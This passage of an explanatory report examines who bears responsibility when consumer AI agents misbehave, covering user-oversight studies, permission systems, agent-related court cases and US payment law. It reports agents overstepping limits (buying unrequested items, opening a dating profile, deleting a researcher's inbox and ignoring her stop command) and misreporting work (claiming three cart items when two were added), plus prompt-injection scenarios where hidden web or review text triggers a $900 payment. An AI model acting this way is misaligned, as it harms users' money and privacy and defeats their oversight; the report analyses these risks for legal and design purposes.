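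The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify a product change. But real users also take steps to avoid permission requests. Sixty-two percent have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

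All of these people write software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three systems:

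- **Approving everything:** participants decided on all 18 actions and blocked 60% of the excessive ones.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the rest, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 54% of those.
- **Rules set in advance:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Together, the rules and the participants blocked only 40%.

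The rules did badly mainly because people used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. The few "never" rules blocked everything they covered.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and few travelers would mind that. The comparison between systems is also imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. Still, participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, even the one that blocked the least.

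Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw only a few requests and could understand them. Most people can judge a request to buy a $25 lounge pass. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" can run any code hidden in the script. In that study, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen.

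Anthropic's solution is to ask users less often. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's apps are moving to a system in which users see few of the agent's actions beforehand. This is probably safer for most people, but it fits badly with the company's terms, which expect users to confirm those actions independently. The company's own experiment is equally good evidence for the new system and against relying on users' confirmation.

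### Do people notice mistakes afterwards?

Users can also check the result once the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. In one task, its billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

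People who often used agents did no better than others, although skilled programmers did better. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

Everyday tasks can be just as hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The employees asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. In a later test, a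 better display helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent.

The agent's report can also mislead the user. In another task, Magentic-UI reported that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Supervision can still help. *Dark patterns* are website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. Supervision improved the results for ten of the 16 designs and worsened them for two. For example, people avoided sharing data through pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time when they supervised the agent, compared with 33%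 when they worked alone.

Users intervened mostly by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. They were slightly less likely to notice the manipulation when working with the agent than when working alone. They almost always looked closely when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

### Do people know what they have granted?

Confidence is also a poor guide to how well people understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of 115 software practitioners said they fully understood their agents' behavior. In the study's earlier interviews, almost half of 18 practitioners described partial understanding or none. Among the 107 survey participants who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People with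 no technical background would probably find it harder to understand their agents and review permission requests.

In the same survey, 59% of the professionals said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But managing email is one of the main things consumers want an agent to do, so many of them are granting access that most of these professionals would refuse.

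The software often makes limited access hard to arrange. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. By default, OpenClaw has access to nearly everything on the user's computer. Shapira and colleagues used separate machines, which let an owner grant access as narrow as read-only use of a calendar, but even these researchers called the setup "messy" and often had to step in by hand.

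### A warning and a dating profile

In January 2026, an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on the chat service Discord that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project" to be used safely by anyone who can't understand how to run a command line.

That advice was honest, and reasonable for a hobby project with a technical audience. But a chat message doesn't reach everyone who installs the program. In August, OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easier and left the sandbox off by default, which made a message like that harder to rely on.

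Jack Luo, a computer science student, would presumably have passed Shadow's test. His agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents interact on people's behalf, but Luo said the profile didn't reflect him authentically.

Luo bears some responsibility because he chose to experiment and gave the agent the vague task of exploring what it could do. But technical skill doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will do with a task like that. A list of permissions would have shown that the agent could use the web, but not that it might look for a partner on its owner's behalf. A spending cap wouldn't have helped either, but requiring the agent to ask before opening an account in someone's name probably would have.

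The news agency AFP also found at least one MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. The argument that users accept the risks doesn't apply to her, because she hadn't accepted any.

### What is fair to ask

The case for holding users responsible is that they chose the agent, know what it is for and are often the only ones who can set sensible limits. Only the buyer of the headset knew it should cost about $40 and could decide which card to give the agent. If someone else paid for every mistake, some users would take less care over such choices. App makers might also restrict agents so heavily that the agents became less useful to careful users.

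The opposing view is that consent is meaningless when people can't see or judge the risk they are accepting. The studies support this view for any task that requires constant attention or technical knowledge. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times may not have considered each request, and most people can't find a hidden instruction in a skill. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that asking people to review long lists of an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

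The first view is more convincing for decisions that people can make once, in advance, about their own money and accounts. It is reasonable to expect users to make these decisions if the software presents the choices clearly. Whether a user's carelessness should reduce their compensation is a separate legal question.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs Nametag, recommends giving agents read-only access or a separate checking account with a limited balance. He also suggests turning on real-time alerts and checking the bank's terms on authorized agents.

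A prepaid card or a separate account without an overdraft limits losses even if the user isn't watching and an attacker has fooled the model. Read-only access offers similar protection, but it prevents the agent from buying anything.

None of the studies above measured how reliably consumers set such limits, and Yan's results suggest that many will postpone the choice if they can. An app could instead ask for a monthly spending limit during setup and start with a low one.

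The limit also has to be enforced outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

| Job | What most users can do | What the software has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | Compare features, price and simple safety ratings | Published security tests that users can compare |
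| Granting access | Name the accounts and folders a task needs | Narrow access by default, with a read-only option |
| Limiting spending | Set a cap or use a separate account | A cap that the model can't change |
| Approving actions | Judge a few requests about money, messages or deletion | Plain descriptions of the consequences, and automated checks for the rest |
| Vetting add-ons | Very little | Screening, and warnings after installation |
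| Watching logs | Respond to an alert | Alerts based on what the tools did, not on the agent's report |
| Revoking access | Switch the agent off and disconnect its accounts | A stop button outside the model and a list of every connection |

Revoking access is easy only if the user can find every connection. Google offers a single setting that stops Gemini from browsing for the user in Chrome. Someone with OpenClaw may have to disconnect the mail account, remove the saved card from the browser and cancel the model provider's access key, each in a different place. Uninstalling the agent doesn't necessarily cancel access that other services have granted it.

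## In law, whose act is it when an agent acts?

The terms that make users responsible for their agents are contracts between the user and the company that supplies the agent. They don't bind the shop where the agent buys something, or a stranger whose photo it uses. In a dispute with the shop or the stranger, a court has to decide whose act it was (attribution) before it can decide who has to pay (liability).

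Most legal rules apply to a person who did something. A contract binds the person who agreed to it, an anti-hacking law punishes the person who broke in, and a negligence claim requires someone who was careless. When an agent submits a $900 payment that nobody has looked at, a court has to attribute the payment to a person before it can apply any of these rules.

### Human representatives and software

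When a person acts through a human representative, the law of agency determines whose act it is. Someone who sends an assistant to buy a headset is the principal. The purchase binds the principal if the assistant had *actual authority*, meaning that the assistant reasonably believed, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wanted it. It also binds the principal if the assistant had *apparent authority*, meaning that the shop reasonably believed, based on something the principal said or did, that the assistant could act for the principal. For example, an employer who has let an assistant order on the company's account for years may have to pay for another order, even after privately forbidding it.

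An assistant who was told to spend about $40 and pays $900 has no actual authority to do so. If the assistant also lacks apparent authority, the principal usually doesn't have to honor the deal, and the seller can seek compensation from the assistant.

Software can't take a human assistant's place in law because it isn't a legal person and can't be sued. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. An AI agent is therefore legally closer to a tool than to a human agent. This can hurt users, who could argue that a human assistant exceeded the authority they gave, but can't argue this about a tool because it has no legal authority.

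### Orders placed by software

US contract law already deals with part of this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. OpenClaw fits this definition well.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. Users therefore can't get out of an order just because software placed it.

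The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it. But this protection applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and E-SIGN leaves that question to other law. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under its official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent, which the comments call a tool, count as the person's own.

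Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some errors. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1, and the shop's system takes the order without offering a chance to correct the mistake. The shopper can cancel if they promptly report it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms.

The user of an AI agent will rarely qualify to undo a purchase under Section 10, which covers errors that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In the headset purchase, the individual asked for the right thing and their own software made the error. Many shops also show the total before the final click, which arguably gives the buyer a chance to correct the error even if only software reads the page. E-SIGN contains no right to undo errors, so the buyer is left with the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly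 helps when the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on attribution concerns the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), rather than contract law. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

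Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarizes how the court understood it to work:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
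3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon's servers.

According to this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court found the clearest explanation in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organizations in support of Perplexity.

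Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to include a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western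 states, paused the order before it took effect.

An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported Chesney's view. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a website may revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily given that party their passwords. Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar view of the new case at the hearing on Perplexity's appeal, saying that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia.

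The court took a different view on August 4 and vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the user did this with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason. California's law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

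Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who was using it, because the user chose the goal but Perplexity's servers determined how to navigate the site. The court resolved this by relying on the fact that all the traffic to Amazon came from the user's computer. It distinguished Power Ventures because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

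### What the ruling left open

The decision concerns only what Amazon was likely to prove, on the evidence so far, under two anti-hacking laws. It does not establish that the user is always the actor. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of wrongful harm. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

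A different design could also lead to a different result. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a company might itself be "accessing" a site if it had more control over the agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. OpenClaw's makers are safer on this point when it runs on a laptop, because the browser is on the user's machine. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's computers, so a court might well attribute the access to OpenAI, even if the user typed the same request.

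This gives developers a legal reason to run agents on the user's computer. Running them on a remote server can be safer, because a browser there can't reach the files on the user's laptop.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues, and on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the court believed, the ruling on access could lose its factual basis.

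Amazon is now relying more on contract law, which has worked for other websites. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over collecting data from public profiles. Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn then won under its user agreement, and hiQ ended up owing $500,000 in damages and facing a permanent ban.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case that may also help Amazon. As Goldman understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets, and the brokers ran it themselves. Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker helps its users, with no clear line yet for when the maker becomes the actor.

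### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

Attribution is easier when a company uses software to deal with its own customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the same site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

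In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

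The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on an inaccurate one. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the argument the tribunal rejected.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone liable on its own, since the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

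The word "used" means the rule covers consumers too. If someone in California sued over a dating profile that an agent had made with their photos, neither the agent's user nor its maker could blame the software. The user could still argue that the app maker should have required approval before the agent opened an account.

### Is an injected action the user's act?

In each of these examples, the law attributes the software's act to a person or company that used or supplied it. But whether the user is responsible for what an attacker makes the agent do depends on the kind of claim.

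Under the CFAA, access has to be intentional. If planted text sent a browser agent into a part of a website that its user had no right to enter, the user might be the one who "accessed" it in the Ninth Circuit's sense, but would not have done so intentionally.

In contract law, much depends on who planted the text. The seller who invented the $900 import deposit committed fraud, and a buyer can generally cancel a contract that the seller obtained by fraud. A court would have little reason to treat deceiving the buyer's software differently from deceiving the buyer. Whether the buyer authorized the payment is a separate question under payments law.

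The case is harder when the seller is honest. Suppose a stranger hides text in a review on a reputable shop's page, and the text makes a customer's agent order four headsets instead of one. The shop receives a normal order from a logged-in customer. If the law treats the agent as the customer's tool, the order is probably binding, because the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. The customer could argue that the shop should have removed hidden text from its reviews.

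The customer might not be much better off with a human assistant. Giving an assistant the account password and a saved card could create apparent authority, so the shop might still be able to hold the customer to the order.

A user would normally be liable for harm to other people, such as fraudulent emails sent to everyone in the user's address book, only if the user was careless. AB 316 wouldn't stop the user from arguing that the attack was unforeseeable. But OpenClaw's developers warn users in the documentation to assume that the model can be manipulated, which weakens that defense. The warning weakens the app maker's position even more, because its developers knew enough to write it and still left the sandbox off by default.

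*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes tracing responsibility by a general "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. The model doesn't have to answer the prompt it receives, and the agent software doesn't have to act on the model's reply. If a tool returns false results, the software should reject them. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole system.

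In the headset purchase, this supports a confirmation step in the Gateway. The principle works less well for the user at the end of the chain, who was free to refuse an agent but had no chance to spot the bad payment before the money was gone. Burgess concedes that people often accept terms "with only half a thought". The principle is a theory of causation, not existing law, and Burgess expects that several parties would have to share responsibility in most complicated cases.

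### Can a shop refuse an agent?

Even if the user is the one visiting the shop, the shop may want to know that software is doing the shopping. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents, according to MLex (2026).

In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon argued that Muse should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part, as a food delivery app should with restaurants. It also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it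 uses them from secure storage.

Shops have a stronger case for knowing when a customer is using an agent than for refusing agents. A shop that recognizes an agent can ask the customer to confirm an order when the total looks odd, which would protect both of them. A complete ban also protects the shop's business. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping agents and told reporters that agents bypass the personalization in its shopping pages.

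The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Some of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which would mainly affect the customer. The court also called the argument about cyber risk "weak". After the hearing, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the court would have reached the same view after that.

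For now, a US shop can use technical measures to block agents and can forbid them in its terms. The ruling may therefore have moved some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. Amazon has little to gain from suing its own shoppers, but it could plausibly close their accounts. Goldman also worries that websites will add more contractual barriers, because people can't research whether they have permission every time they visit a site.

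### Certified delegation

The proposal by Zhang and Xu would let shops refuse only the agents that fail a set standard. It starts from a "delegation right", a customer's right to have software do what the customer may already do in their own account. The right has four limits:

- The customer can revoke it at any time.
- The agent acts as the customer's representative and doesn't become a new account holder.
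- The agent can't do anything that the customer isn't allowed to do.
- The right covers only how the customer uses the account, so it gives the agent's maker no access of its own.

The standard would also limit how often an agent contacts the site and how much data it collects. An agent that ignored a revocation or tried to defeat a security check would have no protection.

The right balance of control between users and the platform depends on the service. Under Zhang and Xu's model, users should have more control where most of the value comes from what they and the agent contribute, as it might in comparison shopping. The platform should have more control where the main danger is to other people, for example on a social network, where an agent could expose the private data of its user's friends.

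Certification could also make attribution easier, because it would require a record of what the customer authorized. But the third limit is too loose to prevent the headset loss, since the customer was free to spend $900 from their own account. The authorization would have to include the task and its price limit, such as one headset for about $40. A shop that could see this limit and accepted a much larger order anyway would struggle to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent's authority. A fraudster would ignore the limit, so the bank would need to see it too.

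## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment?

In the US, who bears the loss depends mostly on how the user paid and who started the payment. Users lose little or nothing when a thief spends money with their stolen card details, but they generally bear the loss when their own agent misunderstands a request. Lawyers disagree about who bears it when an attacker causes the payment through prompt injection, as with the $900 import deposit.

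Two federal laws cover most of these payments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, apply to bank accounts, debit cards and prepaid cards. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z apply to credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both regulations and official comments on how to read them.

### Bank accounts and debit cards

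Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception applies to anyone the consumer has given an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. That person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. If a family member borrows a debit card and spends more than agreed, for example, the consumer is "fully liable". The exception doesn't apply to someone who got the card or code through fraud or robbery.

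For unauthorized transfers, the consumer's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report the problem. The CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three tiers:

| When the consumer reports it | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code is lost or stolen | $50 |
| After that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on further transfers between day 60 and the report |

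Reporting late increases the consumer's loss only if an earlier report would have stopped later transfers. In one of the CFPB's examples, a thief takes $600 the day after stealing a card and $100 two days later. The owner, who knew about the theft from the start but reported it late, loses $50 of the first transfer and all of the second, for a total of $150. A single $900 theft that the owner discovers afterwards should therefore cost the owner no more than $50, even if they take a week to report it.

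A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Someone who writes their PIN on their card keeps the same protection, and so would a user who ignored OpenClaw's security warnings, as long as the transfer was unauthorized.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* requires the bank to prove in court that a transfer was authorized. The Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024) also prohibits any agreement that waives these consumer rights, except in the settlement of a dispute.

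### Credit cards

Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by someone other than the cardholder who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", where the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder is liable for at most $50, however late they report it. According to the CFPB, the cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and similar details.

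The authority test for credit cards is harder on users than Regulation E's, because apparent authority is enough to make a charge valid. State law determines whether apparent authority exists, and a federal appeals court noted in an opinion published by FindLaw that courts rely mainly on ordinary agency law. As with debit cards, the cardholder is also liable when someone they trusted with the card goes beyond what they allowed.

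The comments on fraud favor the user more. Regulation E's comment covers a person who obtained the card or code through fraud, and Regulation Z's also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. Regulation Z's wording describes prompt injection well, because the attacker can cause a payment without holding the card.

Cardholders can also dispute purchases they did authorize. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, they can dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. They can then withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to two billing cycles but no more than 90 days. The rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods they accepted.

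A second right lets cardholders raise a claim against the seller with the card issuer. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* require them to try to resolve the problem with the seller first. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so this right is less dependable when an agent shops online.

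### Is an agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation. OpenClaw is neither, so a user could argue that the exception doesn't apply because they never furnished their card to a "person."

However, the main definition also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorized only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If OpenClaw isn't a person and nobody else was involved, the consumer presumably initiated the transfer with a tool, and the limits on the consumer's liability don't apply. The Ninth Circuit called an agent a tool in Amazon v. Perplexity, although it was interpreting anti-hacking laws.

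A company that runs an agent on its own servers is a person under the regulation. A user who gives that company their card details has arguably furnished an access device, in which case they must pay for the agent's mistakes under the exception. The user therefore bears the loss from an ordinary mistake under either reading. The definition of "person" matters much more when an attacker is involved, because the attacker is certainly a person and the user never gave them the card.

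*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question of whether the user or the bank is responsible "largely settled". It says that people who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for the payments that follow unless they have told the bank that they revoked access or the bank broke its own security procedures. But *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, calls the application of this rule to AI agents "unclear, at best".

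The bankers' doubt deserves some weight because they hold it even though their members would benefit if Goodwin were right. Goodwin is probably right about honest mistakes, but its article doesn't discuss the two main reasons for doubt, which are the definition of "person" and the possibility that an attacker manipulates the agent.

### The $900 headset, four ways

| What happened | The user's likely loss | How much lawyers could disagree |
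|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request and paid by debit card | $900, less any refund from the shop | Little |
| A web page injected the instruction and the agent paid by debit card | Probably $900, but at most $50 if the attacker counts as the one who initiated the payment | A lot |
| A thief reused stolen debit card or bank login details | At most $50 | Little, though Citi's terms for bank logins take a different view |
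| A web page injected the instruction and the agent paid by credit card | Probably nothing | Somewhat |

**The agent misread the request.** Suppose the user asks for a headset and the agent buys a $900 virtual reality headset from an honest shop. The user received something of value, so the payment fails the "no benefit" condition as well as the others. The bank made no error, because it sent the right amount to the right payee. The user can try to return the headset or seek compensation from the agent's maker.

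If a web page injected the instruction to pay, the user's best argument is that the attacker initiated the payment. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) treat a payment as unauthorized when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with the mobile wallet on it. Taking control of a shopping agent with hidden text is fairly similar.

The bank can reply that nobody broke into anything, that the user's own software read a dishonest listing and paid, much as a person might fall for a scam, and that Regulation E's limits cover payments initiated by someone else. The bank's argument fits the regulation's wording slightly better, because the agent entered the card details and submitted the form. A court could still side with the user, especially since the bank has the burden of proof and the WhatsApp message shows the user wanted to spend about $40.

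If the hidden text had asked only for the card number and the fraudster had then made the $900 charge, the user would have a much stronger case. According to the CFPB, a consumer who gives out account details because of fraud has not "furnished" them, and payments made with those details are unauthorized. The user behaved the same way in both versions of the attack, so protecting them in only one is hard to justify.

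**A thief reused stolen credentials.** A hacker might break into an agent company's servers or copy the unencrypted secrets that OpenClaw keeps on a laptop. The CFPB's FAQs cover almost exactly the first case. Under them, if a consumer shares account details with a company and a hacker steals them from the company's computers, the resulting payment is unauthorized. If the thief uses a debit card, the user may not lose even $50, because the major card networks voluntarily waive cardholders' liability for unauthorized payments.

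**The agent used a credit card.** If the attacker "otherwise initiated" the $900 charge through fraud, the user should owe nothing, or $50 at most. If the card issuer insists that the charge was authorized, the user can still dispute it because no headset arrived. The issuer might argue that an import deposit isn't a purchase of goods, but that argument is weak when the fraudster presented the deposit as part of an order.

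Goodwin notes that merchants, not card issuers, bear the loss from such disputes in practice. If the merchant is a fraudster who has disappeared, the loss may fall on the company that processed its payments.

A credit card helps much less when the agent misreads the request. If the shop delivers the virtual reality headset as the agent ordered it, there is no billing error. Still, a credit card is the safer choice for an agent because it gives the user a second way to challenge fraud. A prepaid card with $50 on it is even safer because it limits the loss to $50, whoever wins the dispute.

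### The banks close the door

In October 2026, several large US financial companies announced limits on outside agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describe their policies:

| Company | Policy on outside agents | Related plans |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Agents may not log in to customer accounts or make transactions there | Customers can still give some data services read-only access |
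| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Writing liability rules with agent developers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents from client accounts | Building its own Smart Cash feature for moving idle money |
| Charles Schwab | Agents may not move money; it blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week | Rolling out a product of its own called Charley |

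The Consumer Bankers Association expects people to turn to their bank whenever an agent makes a mistake, even if the bank played no part in it. In one of its examples, a consumer asks for five apples and the agent orders five pounds of them. If agents make many more payments than people do, such complaints could overwhelm systems that banks built for human customers. The bank may also have no contract with the company that made the agent.

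Banks also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-interest products. That would benefit many customers but cost banks money. JPMorgan plans to offer a similar service itself, which suggests that security isn't its only concern.

None of these restrictions would have prevented the $900 loss, because they apply to agents that log in to a bank account. The headset agent used a debit card saved in a browser, so to the bank it was an ordinary card payment. Bank of America's idea that a person should approve the payment would help only if it also covered card purchases.

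### What Citi's terms try to do

Citi has also changed its customer agreement. In the November 2026 version, Citi (2026) warns customers against using third-party agents with its website and app. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the login details the customer gave the agent later leak, Citi treats anything anyone does with them as authorized too. Citi says it has no duty to investigate whether such actions were valid.

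The definition of an agent is strikingly broad. It includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" for the customer, which could describe a password manager.

The clause on leaked credentials conflicts with the CFPB's view. If a hacker steals a login from an agent company, the customer hasn't furnished it to the hacker, so the resulting transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E. Customers can't waive that protection by agreeing to Citi's terms. According to the CFPB's FAQs, any contract that tries to restrict these rights also violates the law. The FAQs are a compliance aid, so a court could disagree with them, but the ban on waivers is in the statute.

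Citi includes an exception for what applicable law permits only in the sentence about the agent's errors and actions beyond its authority, not in the one about leaked credentials. The disclaimer about investigations has a similar problem, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate promptly when a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer.

The terms can still matter. They also cover sole proprietors and some other small businesses, but Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal or household use. For consumers, the clause about the agent's own mistakes probably matches current law. A customer who reads that a theft was "authorized by You" may also never file a claim.

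Goodwin suggests that banks could also restrict the use of their cards with agents. This restriction would cover purchases like the headset, but a bank can't easily enforce it when an agent's payment looks the same as the customer's.

### Will regulators settle it?

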